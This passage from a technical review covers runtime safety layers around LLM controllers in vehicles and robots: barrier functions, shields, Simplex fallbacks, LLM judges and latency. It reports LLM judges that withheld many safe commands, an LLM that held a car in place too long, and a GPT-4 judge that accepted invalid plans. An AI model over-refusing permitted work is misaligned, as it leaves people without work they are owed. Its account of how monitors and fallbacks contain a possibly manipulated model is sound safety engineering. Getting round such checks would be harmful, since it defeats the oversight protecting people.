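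The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink, but the maximum rate of shrinkage falls to zero as the margin does. If the condition always holds, h(t) never falls below h(0)e^(−γt), which stays positive.

Many commands usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the proposed command u_prop by solving

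minimise ‖u − u_prop‖²
subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −γh(x), with u inside the actuator limits.

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly enough for a fast control loop.

For the car, u is the acceleration a. The margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/6), so the condition becomes

a ≤ 6(γh/v − 1).

With γ = 1 per second, the limit at the start is 6 × (45/30 − 1) = 3 m/s², so FASTER's 2 m/s² passes unchanged. After about 0.12 seconds the limit falls below 2 m/s² and the filter begins to reduce the acceleration, whereas the verifier described earlier would let FASTER run for the full second. If the car reached the state with 4 m of margin at 32 m/s, the filter would require braking at 5.3 m/s², and at h = 0 it would require the full 6 m/s². The brakes can supply exactly that, so the program always has a solution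 as long as h is not negative. A filter designed for brakes of 8 m/s² would require more braking than this car could deliver.

It is less obvious how to apply this to an LLM's choice, because there is no command halfway between "left" and "right" that preserves the intention of either. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-LLM*, turn each instruction for a drone into a cone of directions around the intended one. The cone might extend 10 degrees to each side for precise tracking and 60 for emergency evasion. Their "fuzzy" barrier function takes the worst case over the cone:

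h_fuzzy = (smallest gap between the drone's predicted position and any obstacle, over all directions in the cone) − safety distance.

The drone had to chase another drone among obstacles in simulation. With Alibaba's Qwen-max as the model and a store of tactical knowledge for it to consult, the barrier check raised the share of games without a safety violation from 45% to 85%. Without the store, the check raised that share from 60% to 90%, but the drone then caught its target in only 55% of games, compared with 80% for the full system. All these shares are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with about 20 games per version, so the smaller differences may be chance.

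With a working guarantee, 100% of games would have been violation-free. The gap probably arises because, when the check finds a danger, the system hands the drone to a second controller that is also driven by an LLM. The results also depend on the model, which they would not do under a real guarantee. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, violation-free games fell to 65%. Zhao and colleagues describe safety as largely independent of model size. That fits their other measure, the share of time steps without a violation (98.6% for Qwen3-8B and 99.7% for Qwen-max), but a violation in one step can be enough to lose a drone.

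A *shield* avoids the problem of continuous correction by working on the discrete actions themselves. It is a finite-state machine that a program constructs automatically from written safety rules. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, built one for a simulated four-legged robot. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, translated instructions into a 17-bit action that encodes the gait, a speed level from 0 to 15, turning, crouching and jumping. A second string of bits describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. The rules look like this:

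- always, if the terrain is slippery, the speed level is at most 3;
- always, if the slope is above 8, the gait is not a gallop;
- always, if the battery level is below 2, the robot does not jump.

The software builds the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the designers allowed, such as a sudden change from dry to slippery ground. It keeps only the responses that leave the robot able to continue obeying the rules. While the robot runs, the shield looks up the current situation in a table and replaces the proposed action if it is forbidden. Because the shield has internal states, it can also enforce rules about sequences, such as slowing down after a burst of high speed.

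Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 scenarios of 1,000 steps each. When Claude also planned the robot's behaviour, there were 560 rule violations without the shield and none with it. When the planner received an explanation of each correction, its own violations fell to 356, so the shield was still needed. In a separate test, nonsense instructions such as dancing like a kangaroo produced 123 unsafe behaviours without the shield. With the shield there were none, but the robot's average speed level fell from 11 to 7.

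The count of zero violations means that the software works as designed, since the shield's rules also defined what counted as a violation. It is not evidence that the rules prevent a physical robot from falling, since there a sensor has to recognise slippery ground.

### Switching to a backup controller

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had calculated only that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, without analysing the pilot's condition or intentions.

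This is *runtime assurance*, with the pilot as the unproven controller and the automatic recovery as the backup. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. It has an advanced controller that nobody has verified (here, the LLM and whatever carries out its choice), a verified backup controller, and a verified decision module that chooses between them. If C is the safe set of the backup controller, the decision module applies this rule at every step:

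- if the next state would be in C under the proposed command, for every disturbance the model allows, apply the proposal;
- otherwise, apply the backup controller's command.

Testing only whether the next state is free of collisions would not be enough, since the car would still pass after two FASTERs.

Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance from which states the backup controller succeeds. Standard methods do this for plants with linear dynamics and linear limits. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that most real machines have no such direct method (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control). Their alternative needs no verified backup controller, only one stored sequence of commands that is *permanently safe*, meaning that the plant stays within its limits if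 it executes the sequence and then repeats the last command forever.

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller, which may itself be faulty, adds further commands to make a complete sequence that begins with the proposal.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence, or computes its reachable sets if the plant is uncertain.
4. If the new sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is not, or if the check takes too long, the stored sequence remains.
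5. The plant executes the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from the list.

In the running example, the initial stored sequence is "brake fully, then stay stopped". When the model proposes FASTER, the new sequence is "accelerate for one second, then brake fully". The simulated car stops about 4 m before the object, so the module accepts the sequence and the car accelerates. When the model proposes FASTER again, the simulated car would need 40 m more than it has to stop, so the module rejects the new sequence and executes the next stored command, which is to brake. This gives the same result as the formula for h without anyone having to derive it.

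Mehmood and colleagues tested the black-box architecture on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With a required separation of 1,500 feet, the architecture kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart, and in a test with 15 aircraft it kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The architecture also interfered less than the networks did. In a four-aircraft case that both systems handled safely, the networks sent the aircraft on long detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the architecture let them come as close as 1,600 feet.

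### What the guarantees assume

The safety proof for the black-box architecture starts with a stored sequence that is permanently safe. At each step, the module either keeps the rest of that sequence, which is still permanently safe, or replaces it with another that has passed the check, so the plant always has a safe sequence to follow. The proof does not depend on the quality of the proposals. The guarantee would hold even if a random generator replaced the LLM or someone manipulated the model into proposing crashes. The proofs for barrier functions and ordinary Simplex have the same form, because their conditions apply to the command that the plant executes, regardless of its source. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers can replace the advanced controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

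The machine does depend on the LLM to get anything done, since rejecting every proposal would also be safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the advanced controller keeps command at every step if every proposal leaves some safe continuation, the backup controller always finds one when it exists, and the decision module never rejects a safe sequence. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn against using runtime assurance to justify installing a controller that nobody has confidence in.

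The guarantees rely on four assumptions instead of on the LLM. The table shows how little it takes to break each one after the first FASTER action, when the car has 89 m left and needs 85 m.

| Assumption | In the car | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The plant model is right within a known error | The brakes deliver 6 m/s² | At 5.5 m/s² the car needs 93 m |
| The state estimate is right within a known error | The object is 89 m away | It is really 84 m away |
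| The plant starts in the safe set | h is positive when the sensors detect the object | At 30 m/s and 60 m, h is already −15 m |
| The backup works | The brakes respond at once | A delay of 0.2 seconds uses up 6.4 m |

Designers can allow for known errors by assuming the worst case. If the brakes might deliver only 5.5 m/s², h must use that figure, and the first FASTER proposal then fails the check. Each allowance makes the rule layer more conservative. The black-box architecture tolerates errors in the backup controller, but the initial stored sequence must be safe and the actuators must carry it out.

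The assumption that state estimates are correct is probably the hardest to meet, because the rules operate on objects and distances that a neural network has extracted from camera images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that proposes a Simplex layer around such systems. It also calls for perception components to report their uncertainty and to output "unknown" when conditions are outside those they were designed for. The rule layer could then widen its margins or switch to the backup. This helps when an image is blurred, but less when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate.

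### Learned checkers and second opinions

If nobody can write an adequate model or rule, a designer may use another learned system to check the proposal. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict how a traffic scene will develop. DeepSeek V3.2 chooses one of seven actions, such as "speed up", for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The world model predicts the next second for several intensities of that action, and the software picks the one with the lowest penalty. A predicted gap below 3 m adds 100 points to the penalty, a gap d below 8 m adds (8 − d)², and drifting sideways adds more. One hard-coded rule bypasses the predictions and triggers a fallback such as braking if a frontal collision is imminent, and another overrides the result if every candidate breaks a critical limit.

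Over 1,000 simulated trips, the car completed an average of 61% of the route without the world model and 80% with it, and hard braking fell from 207 events per route to 25. The number of trips with a collision fell from four to two, which could easily be chance. The world model clearly improved the car's driving, but the experiment gives little evidence on whether it made the car safer.

The second point calls for caution. Sun and colleagues report the world model's average error, which is 0.34 m in predicted position over one second, but a guarantee needs a limit on the largest error. The penalty also covers only one second. In the running example, it would be zero after the first FASTER, with 89 m left, and still zero after the second, with 56 m left, when braking could no longer prevent a crash. The thresholds are better suited to town traffic, where the stopping distance at 10 m/s is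 about 8 m.

An even simpler method is to ask a second LLM, or the same one again, to check the proposal. In the best-known test, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave GPT-4 100 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner must rearrange stacked blocks under fixed rules. They allowed up to 15 attempts at each problem when a checker was involved.

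| Who checked the plans | Valid plans at the end |
|---|---|
| Nobody, one attempt | 40 of 100 |
| GPT-4 | 55 of 100 |
| VAL, a program that applies the rules of the puzzle | 88 of 100 |

As a judge, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid and rejected only 1 of the 55 that were valid. The first figure overstates how often it would accept a new invalid plan, because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, and the count leaves out invalid plans it had correctly rejected earlier. But the final result is what matters for a machine that executes whatever the judge accepts, and 38 of the 92 plans GPT-4 accepted were invalid.

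VAL's advantage came mainly from the accuracy of its verdicts. GPT-4 reached 74% on 50 problems when told only "valid" or "invalid", and 86% when also given details of the errors. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to arithmetic puzzles and graph colouring. Asking GPT-4 the same question again until a correct checker approved the answer preserved most of the gain. Using GPT-4 as its own judge made results worse in almost all the tasks, this time largely because it rejected correct answers. Even a correct checker cannot supply a plan that GPT-4 fails to produce. This probably explains the 12 failures, because if each of 15 attempts had an independent 40% chance of success, nearly every problem would have ended with a valid plan.

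Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and may well be much better judges. Obi and colleagues had two somewhat newer models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge their household commands directly. Neither model authorised any of the 100 unsafe commands, but GPT-4o also held back 40 of the 83 safe ones, and Gemini held back 73. Both models erred towards caution, whereas GPT-4 erred the other way in the first Blocksworld test. An LLM judge's error rates seem to depend heavily on the task and the prompt, so a designer would have to measure them for each application.

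Better models would not remove the problem of shared errors. Samani and Atkeson note that LLMs with common training data or context can make the same errors, and cite a molecule-design study in which every model tested underestimated the same quantity. If the action selector mistakes a concrete block for a cardboard box, a judge that sees the same image may too. Two models that are each wrong in 1% of cases would both be wrong in 0.01% of cases if their errors were independent, but in up to 1% if they were not. Calculating h avoids these shared errors because h does not depend on what the object is.

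## Which situations go to the rules and which to the model

The margin h shows whether the car can still stop before the object, but not whether it should. Engineers who want to use the LLM's knowledge for that judgment must specify in advance when the model makes it. Published systems use four main criteria, often in combination.

| Criterion | When the model decides | Case for it | Main weakness |
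|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | When measured risk is low | Responses are fast and predictable when mistakes cost most | The model can steer into danger while risk is still low |
| Familiarity | When no rule or stored case matches | Nobody can write a rule for everything | The model has no track record in such cases |
| Failure | When the usual planner is stuck | Calls are rare, and the machine has often stopped already | A planner can be wrong without being stuck |
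| Time | Before operation, while helping to write rules or rewards | Engineers can test the result, and latency disappears | Nothing can interpret a new situation on the road |

The criteria give different results for the car with an unrecognised object 120 m ahead. If danger is the criterion, the model decides for now, because 45 m of margin remain. If familiarity is the criterion, the model decides because nothing stored matches the object (a separate anomaly detector could signal this). If the software consults the model only when the planner fails, it may never do so, because a planner that ignores objects it cannot classify will still plan to drive on. If the model was used only before the drive, the car's response depends on whether someone thought of a rule for unclassified objects.

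A designer can also let the model decide which method handles a situation. In *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving*, the LLM judges whether a scene is simple enough for the faster of two planners. If it underestimates the scene's difficulty, it chooses the faster planner and removes the caution that would have limited the damage.

### Dangerous and new at once

A situation that is both dangerous and new would go to the rules if sorted by danger, but to the model if sorted by familiarity. The argument for the rules is that time is short, a mistake could do serious harm, and nobody has measured how well the model does in such cases. The argument for the model is that the rule's author had other situations in mind, so the standard response may itself do harm. For example, braking hard for a cardboard box could cause a lorry close behind to hit the car.

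The designer can resolve part of the conflict by letting the software ask the model while the rule layer keeps the power to brake. At 30 m/s, the 45 m margin leaves 1.5 seconds for an answer, after which the rule acts whether or not one has arrived. This works only if braking, the standard response, is safe, and it may not be with the lorry behind. Adding the lorry to the safety margin could leave no action that the rules accept, and the designer would then have to choose which kind of mistake to risk.

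### RESPOND: stored responses first, the model last

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RESPOND*, combined danger and familiarity in one driving system. It describes traffic with a grid of five rows, from behind the car to ahead of it, and three columns, for the car's own lane and its neighbours. Each vehicle has a *risk field*, an area on the road that represents the danger around it. The risk value of a nearby vehicle is

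RV = (overlap between its field and the car's own field) / (reference area).

The reference area is the car's own field for vehicles in front and the other vehicle's field for vehicles behind. The software converts each value into a whole number.

| Risk value | Number in the grid | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | 0 | Safe |
| 0.34 to below 0.66 | 1 | Attention |
| 0.66 to below 0.99 | 2 | Danger |
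| 1 | 3 | Critical |

The software gives cells beyond the road edge a 1. For the area close to the car in its own lane, it uses time to collision instead of the risk fields, but only for vehicles within 30 m. That range suits the simulated car, which averages 17 m/s and could stop in about 24 m with the brakes of the running example. At 30 m/s, a warning at that range would come far too late, so any earlier warning would have to come from the risk fields.

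The system has two memories. The first stores complete grids, each with an action, and accepts only exact matches. Each grid has 15 cells with four possible numbers per cell, which makes 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible grids, so most will never have an entry. The second memory stores fragments. The system uses a FRONT or REAR fragment to suggest a response, such as changing lane, and a LEFT or RIGHT fragment to rule out moving to that side.

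At each decision, the software takes the larger of the front and rear risk values. If it is at least 0.75, the following steps apply:

1. If the complete grid matches a trusted entry, the car repeats the stored action without asking the LLM.
2. If only a fragment matches, fixed rules reduce the list of actions to those they consider safe, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (2024) picks one.
3. If nothing matches, GPT-4o-mini receives the risk values and chooses zero-shot.

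Below 0.75, the system can follow the passenger's preferred style. If a stored action is IDLE, the system repeats it. Otherwise, it removes lane changes towards a risky side and then queries GPT-4o-mini.

The third step handles situations that are both dangerous and new, and there RESPOND relies on the model. Chen and colleagues mention a safety check on the LLM's proposals in new situations but do not specify it. Their test suggests that one is needed, because without the fixed rules the LLM attempted unsafe lane changes in 20–30% of high-risk cases.

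#### Learning from a crash

After a collision during a lane change, the software stores both a LEFT or RIGHT fragment that forbids the move in that configuration and the fragment's mirror image. After any other collision, the larger GPT-4o compares the scene before and after the crash and proposes a better action, which the software stores as fully trusted. If the correction was to change lanes instead of staying in the lane, and the risk was at least 0.75, the software also stores a FRONT or REAR fragment.

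The procedure does not replay the crash to check that GPT-4o's correction would have prevented it. One LLM answer is therefore enough to add an action to the trusted memory, which bypasses the LLM and the action filter. Adding a replay in the simulator would be an easy improvement.

Chen and colleagues tested RESPOND in highway-env, in 30-second episodes with one decision per second. An episode succeeded if the car did not collide. GRAD is a driver trained by reinforcement learning, and DiLu is the LLM driver with written memories.

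| System | 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 69% | 47% | 10% |
| DiLu | 70% | 65% | 35% |
| RESPOND without memory | 70% | 55% | 35% |
| RESPOND, complete grids only | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| RESPOND, grids and fragments | 100% | 80% | 70% |

RESPOND drew its 16 memory entries from six crashes, whereas DiLu needed about 40 crashes to reach 70%. The fragments seem to carry over to denser traffic better than complete grids do. When the researchers forced particular collisions and then varied the traffic, one correction prevented all repeats of front and rear collisions and 97% of side collisions. With complete grids alone, it prevented 57%.

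The samples are probably small, since RESPOND's success rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 episodes each. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 84%. The baseline also depends on the settings. Chen and colleagues list a 93% success rate for DiLu in the same four-lane traffic when it made ten decisions a second and averaged 12.9 m/s.

Chen and colleagues applied a danger criterion to driving-style preferences, using them only when risk was below 0.75, which they say keeps the preferences from overriding safety-critical responses. After 20 steps of feedback from a person who wanted a sportier style, average speed rose from 16.9 to 19.4 m/s and success fell from 100% to 80%. Some of the fall may be chance, but we would expect it if choices made at low risk lead to states where no good response remains, as the second FASTER does in the running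 example. A threshold on present risk therefore needs a second rule that checks whether an action will lead to such a state.

#### The 53 recorded cut-ins

Chen and colleagues also used highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They selected 53 lane changes after which the vehicle behind in the new lane came within four seconds of a collision. They reconstructed the scene just before each lane change and had RESPOND choose the driver's action. The system kept its simulator settings and usually had no matching memory, so the test mostly evaluates the LLM with risk values.

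Experts judged RESPOND's action safer than the driver's in 45 of 53 cases (84.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 92%), comparable in 5 and worse in 3. The experiment counted expert opinions, although Chen and colleagues' abstract describes the result as reduced risk. When the prompt left out the risk values, the share of actions judged safer fell to 72.6%.

Having the system choose an action in a recorded scene can show that it reads real traffic data and avoids a choice that turned out badly, but not what would have happened after its choice, because the other vehicles in a recording do not react. The choice of scenes also favours RESPOND because every scene contains a lane change with a bad outcome. A rule that never changed lanes would probably have scored well too. A fairer test would include lane changes that went smoothly, count how often the system wrongly refused them, and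 hide from the experts which action came from the human.

The test exposed two faults. An instruction to keep pace with surrounding traffic was useful in the simulator, but in the test it sometimes made the LLM favour accelerating during a dangerous cut-in. The risk field starts from the front point of each vehicle, so it can be inaccurate for a long lorry.

### Asking only when the planner is stuck

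*LeAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the language model even later. A neural network drives using camera and laser data. If it cannot resolve a situation, a safety controller stops the car, and GPT-4o-mini takes over only after a set waiting time. The language model receives a description of the lanes, signals and road users, with each road user's heading rounded to one of eight directions. It then picks a manoeuvre with a preset path and speed.

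Latency matters little when the car is already standing still. Waiting until then also lets the system loosen its ordinary safety margins, which may be what is blocking the car. At low speed, it applies only basic collision avoidance to the LLM's choice. The rule layer is therefore weakest when the model takes over, which is defensible at walking pace but would not be on a motorway.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without the LLM on long routes in three towns of the CARLA simulator. The driving score is route completion multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation.

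| Town | Driving score, without and with LLM | Route completed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 19.7 and 25.4 | 51% and 65% | 0.42 and 0.41 |
| Town02 | 44.5 and 55.5 | 51% and 79% | 0.88 and 0.65 |
| Town04 | 71.3 and 74.5 | 85% and 89% | 0.84 and 0.84 |

The LLM got the car moving again, but in Town02 the car also committed more violations, possibly in part because it drove further and had more opportunity to. The gain was smallest in Town04, which does not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the towns are in order of increasing difficulty and that the benefit grows with difficulty. The car was also blocked more often in the first two towns, because the LLM sometimes held the car in place for too long.

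A planner that gets stuck may lack a rule rather than judgement. *RAD-LAD* tested this on InterPlan, a set of simulated scenes with added obstacles and blocked lanes. PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scored 42. It could not change lanes and planned its possible paths only once, at the start. When the researchers let it replan at every step, use neighbouring lanes and relax certain traffic rules when blocked, its score rose to 72. Adding a language model's proposed path to the candidates raised the score only to 74, though the model was built on the very small Qwen3-0.6B and a stronger one might add more. An engineer whose planner often gets stuck should still look for missing manoeuvres first. LeAD's test included neither an improved planner nor a random choice of manoeuvre like the one in *AutoAgent0*, so it is unclear how much of LeAD's gain came from the LLM's understanding.

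### Using the model before the drive

Zeng and colleagues used an LLM, o3-mini, to write the decision tree that lasted longer than a live model in ordinary traffic. The tree then drove without calling an LLM. To produce it, o3-mini worked in three roles. As planner, it wrote tactics in plain language, each with a name, a condition and a priority. As coder, it turned them into a Python function. As reviewer, it read the recent movements of all the vehicles after a simulated crash and decided whether the tactic or the code was at fault.

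An engineer can read, test and correct the resulting tree, though this becomes harder as traffic gets denser. With instructions to drive aggressively, the tree grew from 49 nodes with a depth of 10 to 65 nodes with a depth of 34, which is close to one long chain of conditions. Its inputs are also limited to facts such as lanes, positions and speeds, so it could not distinguish a cardboard box from a block of concrete however much it was revised.

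*Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs offline, both as an adviser and as a source of rewards. Anthropic's Claude wrote more than a thousand driving rules, such as slowing down when cross traffic is hidden from view, and the researchers kept about 100 that the CARLA driving simulator could carry out. While the car drives, four conventional programs called agents recommend actions, and an orchestrator combines the recommendations using weights that depend on ASIL, the car industry's scale of safety criticality.

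| Agent | Level | Base weight × level multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | D | 2.5 × 2.0 = 5.0 |
| Situation | C | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| Planning | B | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 |
| Behaviour (comfort) | A | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 |

At equal confidence, the safety agent outweighs the other three agents' combined weight of 4.49. The safety and situation agents can also force a stop. But the designers assigned the levels themselves, so the levels do not mean that anyone certified the software.

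Rules written in advance reflect their author's assumptions about driving conditions. The safety agent declares an emergency when time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. At 10 m/s in town, that leaves 15 m, and the car in the running example needs about 8 m to stop. At 30 m/s, it leaves 45 m, but the car needs 75 m, so it must start braking at the earlier "warning" stage. Azarafza and colleagues set their priorities for urban driving and say that motorways may need different ones.

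OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read summaries of training episodes and suggested changes to the reward for steering through bends. Its first suggestions made the controller worse, with penalties so large that they discouraged progress. After three rounds, the median lane error over the last 200 episodes was 0.063, down from 0.078 with the original reward, and the car completed a median of 160 steps in bends, up from 113. Steering oscillated slightly more often. The experiment did not compare the revised reward with one tuned by a person, or measure whether Claude's 100 rules prevented collisions.

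#### Turning an instruction into a limit

A model can also write a rule while the machine is running and leave conventional software to enforce it. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) does this for a mobile robot. When a person says "Don't go under the standing desk", GPT-4o fills in a form with the type of constraint, the object, a distance to keep, and limits on speed and turning. Image-recognition software finds the object, and a safety filter simulates possible movements at every control step. The filter takes about 2 or 10 milliseconds, depending on the version.

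The LLM interprets each instruction only once, so its latency does not matter after that. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It produced a correct form 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8 times. Asking is the right response to uncertainty, because the filter would enforce a wrong form as strictly as a correct one.

In simulation with perfect sensors, the robot obeyed the instruction in 93–100% of runs, depending on the type of constraint. When given vague warnings such as "Fruits can fall from the trees", it never committed a violation, but it failed to reach its goal in time in 40% of those runs. Feng and colleagues give no formal guarantee of lasting safety, because the filter samples a limited number of movements over a short horizon. The method also needs someone to notice the hazard and mention it, which nobody would have done for the object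 in the car's lane.

### Changing reliance as evidence accumulates

All these systems fix the boundary in advance. Samani and Atkeson argue that a system should instead move it as evidence about the LLM builds up, and they distinguish six ways to do so.

| Dimension | What changes | Example in control | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Who supplies the decision | Hand over to a fallback controller | Another source of decisions |
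| Influence | The weight of the LLM's answer | Blend its command with a conventional one | Something to combine it with |
| Invocation | When to ask again | Request new commands early if a verifier disagrees | A way to continue without a new answer |
| Oversight | Whether to check an answer first | Run a reachability check on each command | A check |
| Persistence | How long an answer stays in force | Abandon the current commands if a verifier disagrees | A way to continue without them |
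| Latitude | Which options the LLM has | Limit how far a command may move the robot | Enforcement outside the LLM |

Designers can use these dimensions to restrict the model without removing it. A car maker with doubts about a new language model could shorten the time each answer stays valid, or let the model change speed but not lanes. Adjusting the model's influence works better for quantities such as target speed than for choices of lane.

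Samani and Atkeson would estimate reliability separately for each type of input and assign each type to the source that is most reliable on it. In RESPOND, this would mean comparing the LLM with the stored responses for each kind of traffic pattern and adjusting the 0.75 threshold accordingly.

Whether to check an LLM's actions depends on how serious the errors are and how much burden the check adds, as well as on error rates. Suppose an LLM picks a harmful action in 20 of 1,000 cases, and a check catches 18 of them but also rejects 49 of the 980 good actions. The check is worthwhile if preventing 18 harms outweighs the burden of running 1,000 checks and rejecting 49 good actions. If a better model makes only 2 harmful choices, the same check prevents about 2 harms and still rejects about 50 good actions. A designer might then drop the check for a heat pump but would keep it for a car. Where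 even rare errors matter, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that stays in place however reliable the LLM seems.

Good estimates are hard to get during operation because developers cannot tell from driving records how the LLM would have done in cases that the rules handled. Samani and Atkeson suggest sending a random share of cases to each alternative, which is reasonable for heating but not when a collision is imminent. Developers also need to record the LLM's answer before any filter changes it, and to make new estimates after a model update.

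New situations are the hardest to assign, because designers most want the model to handle them but have the least evidence of how well it will. To show with 95% confidence that harmful choices occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 comparable cases with no harmful choices, and a situation that nobody has seen before has no comparable cases.

Some evidence from driving supports using an LLM selectively. In *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a fast planner runs continuously and a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, supplies guidance. At each frame, a small trained network called the gate decides whether to query the LLM again, reuse its last guidance or ignore it. The test used difficult scenes from nuPlan.

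| When the software asks the LLM | Score | Average time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 65.00 | 0.80 s |
| Every fifth frame | 64.27 | 0.32 s |
| When the gate chooses, about 19% of frames | 67.28 | 0.32 s |

The gate did better than a fixed schedule with almost the same number of calls, so the timing of the calls mattered. The option to ignore the LLM also helped, since the score fell to 66.71 without it. In one straight-road scene, the car crashed under constant guidance but avoided the collision with three calls. When Ang and colleagues tested fixed schedules on 14 types of scene, the best schedule ranged from querying every frame to querying every fiftieth, and for one type it was best never to query. They also point out that in VLMPlanner, an earlier system, no trigger based on scene difficulty scored higher than constant querying. A scene's apparent difficulty therefore seems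 to be a poor guide to whether the LLM will help.

This gate learned its policy before the test and did not update it from experience, so it is only a partial example of what Samani and Atkeson propose. They describe studies of adaptive reliance as emerging but limited. Several of their examples come from optimisation, where a poor suggestion wastes one experiment and the result is soon known. One system, BORA, queries its LLM for suggestions only when its own search stalls, and it found values up to 67% better than an optimiser that relied on the LLM alone. Vehicles provide much less feedback of this kind because serious errors are rare and nobody can repeat them safely.

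Even the fixed boundaries have had little testing. Chen and colleagues removed several parts of RESPOND in turn but did not try other values for the 0.75 threshold. Zeng and colleagues compared rules written offline with a live model. None of these driving studies compares danger, familiarity and failure as triggers for switching between the rules and the model while keeping the model, planner and traffic the same.

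## Keeping the plant safe while the model is answering

In the running example, a car at 30 m/s covers 51 m in 1.7 seconds, the latency that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 choosing lanes. That leaves 69 m before the object, but the car needs 75 m to stop, so even a correct decision to stop would come too late.

Braking gently during the wait keeps the car in the safe set for longer. Suppose the car slows at 3 m/s² from the moment its software raises an alarm. After 1.7 seconds it has covered about 47 m and slowed to 24.9 m/s. About 73 m remain, and stopping takes 24.9²/12 ≈ 52 m. With this braking the car leaves the safe set after about 3.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds at constant speed. Even slowing at 0.7 m/s², roughly what a driver gets by lifting off the accelerator, is enough to keep the car in the safe set during a 1.7-second wait.

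### How long the wait is

In *Steins;Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) timed several language models driving in highway-env with the same five actions as the running example. The third column converts each latency into the distance a car travels in that time at 30 m/s.

| Model | Average reply | Distance at 30 m/s | Average speed of the simulated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 s | 8 m | 9.5 km/h |
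| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.97 s | 29 m | 75.3 km/h |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.86 s | 56 m | 67.6 km/h |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.05 s | 62 m | 72.0 km/h |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 20.31 s | 609 m | 81.0 km/h |

At constant speed, the car's 45 m margin is long enough to cover the reply time of only the first two models, and the fastest one drove at jogging pace. None of the simulated cars crashed, even when a reply took 20 seconds, presumably because the simulator waits for each action.

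An average response time doesn't show how long the slowest replies take. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured LLMs directing a humanoid robot. With GPT-4o-mini, the median time per command was 4.4 seconds, but one command in twenty took more than 13 seconds, including calls to software tools and waits caused by the provider's rate limits. Times varied much less with a small Qwen3 model on a local graphics card, where the median was 1.3 seconds and one command in twenty took more than 1.7 seconds.

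Delay may do little harm up to a point and a great deal beyond it. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026), robots completed about 88% of their tasks at up to five times the shortest decision latency, but only 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty times. The paper also simulated a language model and a motor controller sharing one processor. When the controller could not interrupt the model's computations, the controller missed 74% of its deadlines, and faster memory hardware alone reduced this only to 72%. The fast loop is usually assumed to keep running during a model call, but this requires either a separate processor or one that lets urgent work interrupt the model.

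Unfamiliar conditions can make delay more dangerous. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) compared 4,000 paired episodes of a simulated robot. Delay was nearly harmless when the camera had the same viewpoint as in training, but became a major source of unsafe behaviour when the viewpoint shifted. The experiment covered only one robot policy and one set of tasks, but it suggests that delay tests in ordinary conditions can underestimate the danger in unusual ones, where designers most want to consult an LLM.

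### AESOP: keeping several recovery plans open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that plans ahead for an LLM's response delay. A small, fast model checks whether the scene is unusual. If it is, a slower LLM decides whether the robot should continue or carry out one of several recovery manoeuvres, and a planner keeps those manoeuvres possible until the LLM answers.

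#### Raising the alarm

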